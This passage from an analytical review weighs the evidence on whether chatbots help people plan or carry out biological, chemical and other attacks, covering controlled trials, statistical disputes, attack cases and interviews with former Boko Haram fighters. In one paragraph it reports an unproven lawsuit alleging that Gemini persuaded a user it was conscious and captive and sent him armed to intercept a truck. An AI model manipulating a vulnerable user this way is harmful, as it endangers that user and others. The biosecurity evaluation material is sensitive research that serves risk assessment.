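The table shows larger gains for experts than for students, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its refusals. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

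### The dispute over the significance threshold

None of OpenAI's differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The correction guards against false alarms. OpenAI tested five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would be:

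*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%*

Correcting for all 50 tests lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.1%. A trial with 25 people in each arm will rarely meet that threshold unless the effect is very large.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argues that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He writes that it suits researchers who try many unrelated tests and report whichever one succeeds, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its report that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

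Marcus is right that 50 separate tests are a poor way to answer one overall question. But his alternative works best if the researchers choose total accuracy as their main outcome before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick accuracy because it happened to improve, which the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus himself calls for a larger trial of experts with a single test registered in advance.

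His other statistical arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compares this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably have done better on every task. He also points out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, a difference at least this large in its users' favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

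OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" is also hard to defend. The company admits that its trial could detect only very large effects, so failing to find one doesn't show that the true effect is mild. The results are best read as weak evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts to some extent. OpenAI warns that, in tests of dangerous models, missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm.

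### Anthropic's ratios

Gupta and colleagues compare their own trial with several Anthropic trials. A 2024 trial had 30 experts in three arms and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A 2025 trial, with eight to ten people in each condition, found that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model.

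These ratios do not show how good the plans were. A ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 30% to 76% of the available points, or from 10% to 25%, which might still be a useless plan. The ratio also depends on the control group's score. If that group scores 50%, even a perfect chatbot can only double the score. A developer who recruits better-educated volunteers could therefore get a smaller ratio from the same model.

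Chance can also strongly affect results in groups of this size. In an invented example, nine people without a chatbot average 30 points out of 100 and nine with one average 55. If the standard deviation within each group is about 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 5 to 45. Such a trial could show that the chatbot helps, but not whether the effect is small or large.

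### Questions instead of plans

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, wanted to improve on these small trials of single models. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some with set questions and some that required programming, and compared work done with a choice of several leading chatbots from 2025 to work done with only the web. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the set questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one programming task in one condition. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants in the control condition had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

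In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with chatbots, a gain of 12 percentage points. The paper describes novices with chatbots as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, although people with chatbots got most of the questions wrong.

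Chatbot users did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, which was the longest task, they scored 53% and the control group 58%. Everyone doing this task received the scientific paper it was based on, and the researchers suspect that this made it a test of reading rather than searching. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other sets may have come from finding the right information, and giving the control group a good manual might have narrowed the gap. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

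Novices with chatbots also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four question sets for which the study had expert scores. The comparison was unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90. The result shows what novices can achieve with chatbots and enough time, but not that they know more than experts.

Chatbots working alone often did better than novices using them. On a set of questions about molecular biology methods, the best chatbot scored 49% alone, while novices with chatbots scored 25%. About half of the chatbot users expressed uncertainty when chatbots gave different answers, and novices are poorly equipped to judge which answer is right. On another set, people with chatbots scored 28% and the best chatbot alone scored 21%, but some participants had found questions from that set posted online.

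Testing the chatbot alone would therefore have overestimated what most of these novices could do with it. But the gap means that uplift could grow even if the models don't improve, because people could learn when to trust them.

### Generative and revisionist uplift

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues again tested written plans, this time for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It distinguishes generative uplift, the improvement when people write a plan from scratch with a model, from revisionist uplift, the improvement when they use a model to revise a plan they wrote without one.

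The study had three groups for each kind of weapon. One planned for a day with the model, and another planned for a day without it. The third planned without the model for six hours on the first day, then came back for four hours to revise the plan with it. The researchers measured generative uplift by comparing the first group's plans with all the plans written without the model, and revisionist uplift by comparing the third group's revised plans with its originals.

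For at least one kind of weapon, the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions. A model might help someone with no plan but lead someone with a reasonable plan to replace correct steps with wrong ones. It could also be good at finding gaps in a plan but bad at writing one. The revised plans received four more hours of work, so a fall in their scores would be more informative than a rise.

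The gain of 0.88 points for OpenAI's experts would have fallen just short of Gupta and colleagues' threshold for material uplift, which is 10% of the scale, or 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10. They also require uplift both in writing plans from scratch and in improving existing plans, which is odd because a real attacker needs only one of these.

The study tests reliability separately, using thresholds taken from history. Gupta and colleagues looked up how often past plots had led to the use of a weapon, then asked whether experts gave the plans made with the model at least the same chance. For nuclear plots, they used the share of known thefts in which nobody recovered the material.

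| | Threshold from past cases | Experts' average estimate with the model | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 17% | 8% | No |

This method sets the lowest threshold where attackers have failed most often. The 11% for chemical plans would have exceeded the radiological threshold, and the 23% for radiological plans would have fallen below the chemical and biological ones. The radiological threshold is also uncertain because it comes from three successes in 42 plots. Most importantly, the test has no control group. If plans written without the model had the same estimated chance of success, the model could exceed the threshold without adding anything. The requirement of material uplift makes up for this, but the reliability figures themselves do not measure uplift.

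The baseline is also unclear. According to the study, people without the model had a search engine "instead", which may mean that people with the model did not have one. If so, the trial compared a chatbot against a search engine, and it may have underestimated what a person can do with both.

The researchers recruited only people with limited training, arguing that experts' existing skill would inflate the measured effect. A control arm would prevent this, because its experts would be just as skilled. Excluding experts makes sense if the question is whether a model creates new attackers, but then the study can't test whether models help experts more, as OpenAI's results hinted.

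### Why the later results are larger

The table sets the main trials side by side.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Plan, up to 80 hours each | 0.22 points lower on a scale of 1 to 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 100 | Five written tasks, up to 5 hours | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |
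| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | Plan | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and programming, up to 13 hours | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Plan, 6 hours, plus 4 for revision | Material uplift for one of four kinds of weapon |

Despite reports of fourfold uplift, results did not change consistently from 2024 to 2026. The largest trial found no material uplift for biological weapons, which all the other trials in the table studied.

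Better models very probably account for part of the increase in measured uplift. The most direct evidence is an Anthropic trial that compared two models, in which the more capable one gave more uplift (2.53 versus 1.70). But each condition had so few people that chance could explain much of the gap.

The choice of task can matter just as much. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, uplift ranged from none on the longest task to a fourfold increase in the score on one set of questions. The researchers added a chatbot halfway through and found no significant difference in the results. Gupta and colleagues used a single model and also got different results for different weapons. Chatbots are well suited to questions with definite answers, but a long plan requires many judgements that nobody can look up. Some of the growth since 2024 may therefore come from giving people tasks that chatbots are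 good at.

Scoring can magnify a modest improvement. On several of the question sets used by Zhang and colleagues, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list to get credit. Suppose there are five statements and a person judges each one correctly 55% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If a chatbot raises the 55% to 70%, that chance rises to 0.70⁵, or about 17%. The same improvement can be reported as a 1.3-fold increase in accuracy per statement or a more than threefold increase in fully correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also measured partly correct answers, and chatbot users did better on those too, so the uplift is real even though its apparent size depends on the scoring.

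Larger samples cannot explain the larger effects, because adding participants makes an estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise it. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with 57 people, fewer than OpenAI had. The Amazon study's 527 participants were also split into 12 groups of 35 to 49, so each comparison involved far fewer people.

Refusals are another possible cause. They hampered people using one of RAND's two chatbots and the students in OpenAI's study. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their chatbot users indicated no difficulty with safeguards, although this counts anyone who did not mention a problem. A chatbot that refuses less often will show more uplift even if it has no additional information to give.

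Researchers cannot tell from the existing data how much each cause contributed to the change, because no two of these trials differ in only one respect. They could test the causes separately by giving RAND's original tasks to new volunteers, some with search alone, some with a chatbot from 2023 and some with a current one. Open-weight models from 2023 are still available. If the same experts graded all the plans and only the current chatbot raised the scores, better models would probably explain the change.

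A year after its trial, RAND published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users. This does not contradict the trial, which tested older models. But the examples have no control group, so, like prompt tests, they do not measure uplift.

### What a plan's score predicts

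A score on a written plan is an expert's opinion of a document, so it is reasonable evidence that the writer had access to good information but weaker evidence that he understood it. Zhang and colleagues found signs that participants' answers often contained text written by a chatbot. Someone who pastes in a good paragraph gets the same score as someone who could have written it, but he may not know what to do when something unexpected happens. Copied text is still of some use to him, because he can ask the chatbot again.

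Experts also disagree about how likely a plan is to succeed. In the Amazon study, technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorist operations gave them 19.6%. When rating a single stage, the experts had to assume that all earlier stages had succeeded, so a high score for one stage does not mean that an attacker would reach it.

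Walsh (2024) warns that RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their conclusions, because they tested planning and access to information but not the ability to make a weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has worked with OpenAI on later tests, also notes that the GPT-4 trial focused on written tasks. OpenAI found that so much dangerous information was already easy to get that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. If so, a chatbot could considerably raise a plan's score while barely changing the chance of a successful attack. Trials with physical tasks test some of the practical skills that written trials leave out.

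Low scores are not entirely reassuring either. None of RAND's plans reached the satisfactory range, with or without a chatbot, which suggests the teams were far from being able to carry one out. But the teams had limited time, while a real attacker could keep working, test parts of the plan and learn from failures.

An attacker would also have to notice his failures. When chatbot users in the trial by Zhang and colleagues said they were 100% confident, their accuracy averaged only about 45%, compared with about 35% in the control group. A confident mistake lowers a written test score by a few points, but in a real attempt it can ruin every later step.

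## Controlled trials in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work, not just write about it. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

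Participants worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials. Three tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed what the researchers call the core sequence, and the other two were measuring exercises. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to work out a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

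The chatbot group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off, so refusals were probably less of a problem than in the early written trials.

The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot. They still did not know when they lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, which would otherwise be a warning sign.

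### The main result

| Task | With chatbots | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measuring exercise | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 |
| Second measuring exercise | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

(Most of the success rates for single tasks are calculated from the published differences and ratios.)

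Four people with chatbots completed the core sequence, compared with five without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either.

The cell-growing task came closest to showing that chatbots helped. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% with chatbots against 62.5% without) and this probability fell to 2.5%. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 1.25%, which neither result meets.

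Chatbot users also grew their cells about six days sooner on average, and more of them started each task. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers recorded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through. Still, someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given six months.

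### How ratios of 0.79 and 1.4 can both be right

So few people finished the core sequence that Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to combine the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from rough assumptions about which effects are plausible and updates them with the data. The analysis allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that chatbots make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the analysis and its assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range.

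Only nine people completed the core sequence, so two more successes in the chatbot group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The Bayesian estimate instead measures success at single tasks, and it is based on far more data, about 280 successes.

A modest benefit could easily have failed to show up in the main result. If chatbots multiplied the completion rate by 1.4, from 6.6% to 9.2%, about seven people in a group of 77 would be expected to finish, but four or fewer would finish about 15% of the time.

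The trial doesn't prove a modest benefit, because the credible interval includes ratios below 1. The estimated probability that chatbots help at all on a typical task is 85.5%. The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, even though fewer people finished it with chatbots than without. The estimate is above 1 because the analysis also uses results from tasks on which chatbot users did better. That is reasonable if chatbots help about equally with all the tasks, but the DNA results give some reason to doubt that they do.

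The trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect.

### What experts expected

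In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results while it was under way.

| | With chatbots | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
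| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, even for people who had no chatbot. This shows why a trial needs a control arm. If the researchers had used the virologists' 30% estimate as their baseline, they would have concluded that chatbots made novices perform much worse.

Respondents expected uplift in the laboratory to raise the risk of a real outbreak, but by a smaller factor than the uplift itself. They considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of chatbot users and 5% of the control arm succeeded, a fivefold uplift. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are opinions, but they fit the argument that better information raises the chance of success by a smaller factor when other obstacles remain.

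### What the control arm was not allowed to do

The control arm could use search engines, videos, scientific databases and online textbooks. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Participants in both arms could read forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and chatrooms so that nobody could get help from another person. Nobody was allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions.

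The ban on AI seems to have worked fairly well. Of the 76 people in the control arm, 65 said they had never used AI tools during the study, four admitted using them occasionally or once, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change any of the conclusions.

These rules make the trial a clean comparison with web search before AI, much like OpenAI's 2021 baseline. An attacker today also has AI summaries, and the measured uplift would probably have been smaller if the control arm had seen them too.

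The effect of the ban on human help is harder to predict, because it applied to both arms. Suppose that, without a knowledgeable contact, 6% of people succeed with the internet alone and 9% with a chatbot as well, which is an uplift of 3 percentage points. A contact could change this in two ways:

| | Internet alone | With a chatbot as well | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
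| Contact answers the same questions as the chatbot | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| Contact also corrects the chatbot's mistakes | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

For basic questions, the middle row seems more likely, because a person who can ask an experienced friend has less need of a chatbot. The trial may therefore overstate uplift for a member of an organised group. The ban is more realistic for someone who plots alone, although he could still post a question in a forum and might get a good answer.

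On balance, the restrictions probably made it easier for chatbots to look useful. The chatbot group still did no better on the core sequence, which strengthens the evidence against a large benefit from these models. But other features of the trial could have hidden uplift. An attacker may have more than eight weeks and can read at home. He also has to find a workplace and materials, but the researchers supplied both, so chatbots could not help with that.

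### A pilot study in which experts helped

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was published in December 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with only the internet. Participants who failed could try again and, unlike in the later study, an expert gave brief guidance to anyone in either group who was stuck.

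| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The threefold difference in the first row is not statistically significant. If ChatGPT had no effect, a gap at least this wide in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Even four successes against one would not have been significant. In the last row, the groups differ by only one person.

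The expert guidance also makes the baseline hard to interpret, because the control group had the internet and, when it mattered most, a specialist's advice. The gap narrowed between the first and second attempts, as one would expect if the experts' advice replaced some of the chatbot's. But with five people in each group, chance could explain the narrowing just as well.

A study this small is better at showing how people use a chatbot than how much it helps them. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but it confused volunteers by inventing details about the equipment, including a red button that did not exist. The text-based model they chose instead seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that some people said reading them slowed their work.

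### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible procedures for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a chatbot, and that models were significantly more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments.

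The fivefold figure measures uplift on written procedures, so it belongs with the results on paper tasks, even though the institute used a real laboratory to test this ability.

The statement that novices can succeed at laboratory work does not show uplift, because novices can also succeed without a chatbot. Three of the five people in the Los Alamos control group did so, with some expert help, and so did five of the 76 in the larger trial. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report among earlier laboratory studies that were small, short or both.

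### Why chatbots helped more on paper

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. The baseline completion rate in the laboratory trial was similar, at 6.6%, so the same odds ratio would have raised it to about 23%. The laboratory trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 and a better chance of detecting one of 4. Its low completion rate therefore explains why its estimate is so uncertain, but probably not why it didn't find an effect as large as the one on the written questions.

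Both trials used chatbots from 2025, so older models cannot explain the difference either. It more likely comes from the work itself or from how people used the chatbots.

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows how a skilled person moves and what a good result looks like. (The chatbot group could choose among several chatbots, which may have divided their votes.) The results for individual tasks fit the explanation poorly. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the control arm succeeded without a mentor, and chatbots came closest to showing a significant benefit on this task. They were least useful for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty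 lay in analysing data on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, use the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to offer a different explanation for the DNA task. According to the original analysis, 56 chatbot users had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. But many had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method. The success rate among those who could have succeeded was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

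The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect answers at this stage, so bad advice was a substantial obstacle. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right ones, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the chatbot group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right materials despite bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

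Wrong answers could also explain part of the contrast with paper tasks, because a wrong choice early in a laboratory task can make weeks of careful work useless, while a wrong answer to a written question loses only one mark.

Many participants may also have used the chatbots poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a chatbot identify what had gone wrong. People who used chatbots more did not do detectably better at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence that better use wouldn't help, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot group came to think less of the chatbots' help, while the control group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them.

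The age of the models matters when applying the result today. Participants had only mid-2025 models until GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but testing a model's advice shows only whether the advice has improved, and the written trials found that people do not always use it well.

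Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that such trials should run about every six months. Four new leading models came out during his trial. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the money. He warns that it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of chatbots in the real world.

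After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the chatbot group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A trial with 77 people in the chatbot group could not reliably distinguish either figure from the 5.2% who completed it in 2025.

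## Attack cases, fighters' accounts and expert assessments

The volunteers in a trial do a harmless task and don't want to hurt anyone. Records of real attacks and interviews with former fighters cover people who did want to, but they have no control group, so researchers have to reconstruct the counterfactual afterwards.

### What the collections count

Tech Against Terrorism, which built the benchmark with a search baseline, also keeps a tracker of public cases. In July 2026, The National reported 30 cases with a combined death toll of more than 70. Ingram, in *the handler was the app*, puts the number at more than 30 and describes the scope as AI acting as "an operational assistant to terrorism or mass violence". He adds that the cases involve at least 11 AI tools. (The National appears to attach those 11 tools to a single bombing, which is probably a misreading.)

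Such counts depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. A count of "mass violence" includes a school attacker with no political aim, whom a stricter collector would leave out. Propaganda is excluded if the AI must have served as an "operational assistant", but other collectors include it. For example, the Middle East Media Research Institute's November 2025 collection covers three years of AI use by groups such as Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hezbollah and by their sympathisers. It includes posters and music videos as well as attack planning, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025).

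Suppose the press has reported 40 cases, of which 22 involve only propaganda, 8 are attacks without a political motive, and 10 are terrorist plots in which somebody asked a chatbot for help with planning. Depending on their rules, collectors could correctly count all 40 cases, 18 if they exclude propaganda, or 10 if they also exclude attacks without a political motive.

The death toll counts everyone who died in attacks that involved AI, whether or not AI caused their deaths. A single attack can also change the total a great deal. The Algemeiner's article mentions the attacker who killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans in 2025, and those deaths would be a fifth of the toll of 70.

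The number of attackers who use chatbots can also rise without any rise in uplift. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe rapid growth, but use by everybody else was growing too. If there are 50 attacks a year and attackers use chatbots at the same rate as other adults, an increase in general use from 20% to 60% of adults would raise the number of attacks by chatbot users from 10 to 30, with the total still at 50.

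### Use, contribution and necessity

A woman who drives to a wedding with a navigation app has used the app. If she takes a particular turn because of it, the app has contributed to her journey. It was necessary only if she would have missed the wedding without it. With good road signs, she might have arrived at the same time without the app.

Chat records can show that an attacker used a chatbot. Showing that the chatbot contributed to the attack takes more evidence, because investigators must compare its answers with what the attacker then did. Showing that it was necessary takes more still, because that depends on what the attacker would have done without it, which no chat record contains.

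Many case descriptions conflate these claims. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, calls AI's role "pivotal" because AI provided information that facilitated the harm. That reason supports, at most, the claim that AI contributed. A library book can also provide information, but few people would call it pivotal if the attacker already had similar books at home.

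Uplift doesn't require necessity in every case. If a chatbot raises the success rate from 12% to 15%, then 12 of every 15 successful attackers would have succeeded anyway, provided the chatbot never turns a success into a failure. The share of successes that needed the chatbot is:

*(15% − 12%) / 15% = 0.2, or 20%*

In a list of 30 such attacks, about 6 would have failed without the chatbot, and nobody could say for certain which 6. Even if the chatbot doubled the success rate, half of them would have succeeded without it. Showing that one attacker didn't need his chatbot therefore doesn't show that chatbots give no uplift.

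### Four cases

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available online and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

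The police statement establishes that the man used the chatbot. He seems unlikely to have needed it, because he had years of military training and, if OpenAI is right, could have found the same answers with a search engine. But OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Someone independent could put his questions to a search engine and time how long the answers take to find. If it took ten minutes, the chatbot probably made little difference to the outcome, although it could still have affected his timing or choice of method.

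There is better evidence that a chatbot contributed to the car bombing that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism, quoted by The National, links the plot to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell whose "in-house engineer" used both ChatGPT and YouTube for technical research. The press account doesn't separate their contributions. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so it would be rash to assume that ChatGPT provided most of the help. The man was also skilled enough to be called the cell's engineer, and he might have managed with videos alone. Investigators could learn more by arranging his chats and viewing history chronologically and checking which came just before each change of plan.

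In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. DW reports that he had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A knife attack requires hardly any information, and help with a manifesto does not make such an attack easier to carry out. The help might have mattered if he would not have attacked without leaving a manifesto, but only evidence about his state of mind could show that.

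The fourth case involves no technical help. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini convinced a 36-year-old Florida man that it was conscious and being held captive, and sent him, armed, to intercept a truck near Miami airport. No truck came, and he later took his own life. Ingram stresses that these allegations are unproven. Google says that Gemini identified itself as AI and repeatedly referred the man to a crisis line.

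If the allegations are true, it is far more plausible that the chatbot was necessary here than in the other three cases, because the man had no recruiter, group or ideology that could have given him the same belief. The right baseline is the same man going through the same divorce without the chatbot, and a search engine would be useless as a baseline. Yet many collections of cases would leave him out because he carried out no attack and belonged to no movement.

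### Who is missing from a list of attacks

A list of AI-assisted attacks leaves out people who asked a chatbot for help and then gave up, followed bad advice, or were caught because of what they had typed. The table shows three hypothetical scenarios in which someone compiling such a list would find the same 30 attacks.

| | Plotters who used a chatbot | Their attacks | Success rate with a chatbot | Success rate without one |
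|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots help | 100 | 30 | 30% | 15% |
| Chatbots make no difference | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15% |
| Chatbots hinder | 300 | 30 | 10% | 15% |

In the last row, 270 plotters used a chatbot and never carried out an attack. A reader of the list who did not know about them could not tell that chatbots had made plotters less successful.

Lists of cases also leave out some successful attacks that involved chatbots. Investigators may not search a dead attacker's chat history, and a company has no records if he ran an open-weight model on his own computer. The press is also more likely to report that an attacker used ChatGPT than that he used a search engine. Some of these biases make chatbots look more dangerous than they are and others less, and they may not cancel out.

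Collectors could reduce the problem by including foiled and abandoned plots and recording every source each plotter used, much as Gill and colleagues did for the internet. If 40% of the people who completed an attack had used a chatbot, and so had 40% of those who failed, that would be some evidence against large uplift. But plotters choose whether to use chatbots, and those who do may be younger, lonelier or more careless than the rest, so the comparison would not be equivalent to a trial. If police catch many plotters through their chats, chatbot users will also be more common among the failures, even if the technical advice was good.

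### What former Boko Haram members describe

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy has gathered the most detailed evidence on chatbot use inside an armed group. In summer 2025 and early 2026, she held 57 interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province. Some had been technical specialists and others mid-level commanders. According to ADF Magazine, their last involvement was in 2024, so their accounts mostly concern chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which were less capable than today's.

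According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described using AI to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, plan raids and review what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions set up special units that put questions to the chatbots and passed the answers down. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots.

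One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack because it had enough fighters, and 60 of them died. He said AI helped them learn that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Others spoke of more powerful bombs. Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire that a former commander told her "Trial and error can kill you", while AI gives accuracy.

The best-known story concerns trenches that the Nigerian army dug around its bases to stop attackers on motorcycles. In Ingram's retelling, a commander saw a motorcycle jump in a film and asked a chatbot how his men could do the same. It gave him steps, mechanics worked on the motorcycles, and the riders practised until they stopped falling into the trenches and then took the base.

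If the story is accurate, the group got the idea from a film and the skill from practice, and the chatbot contributed some technical knowledge. A group with mechanics and internet access probably could have got that knowledge from a good mechanic or some motocross videos instead. The chatbot may have saved it weeks of failed attempts, or only an afternoon of searching.

### How far the accounts can be checked

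Juelich interviewed each person about twice, which gave her some chance to notice if a story changed. Members of two rival factions also independently described special units and foreign trainers, which lends their accounts some support. Juelich told France 24, in a report Modern Ghana carried as *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, that she had worked on the group for almost a decade and that people needed a lot of trust before they would talk.

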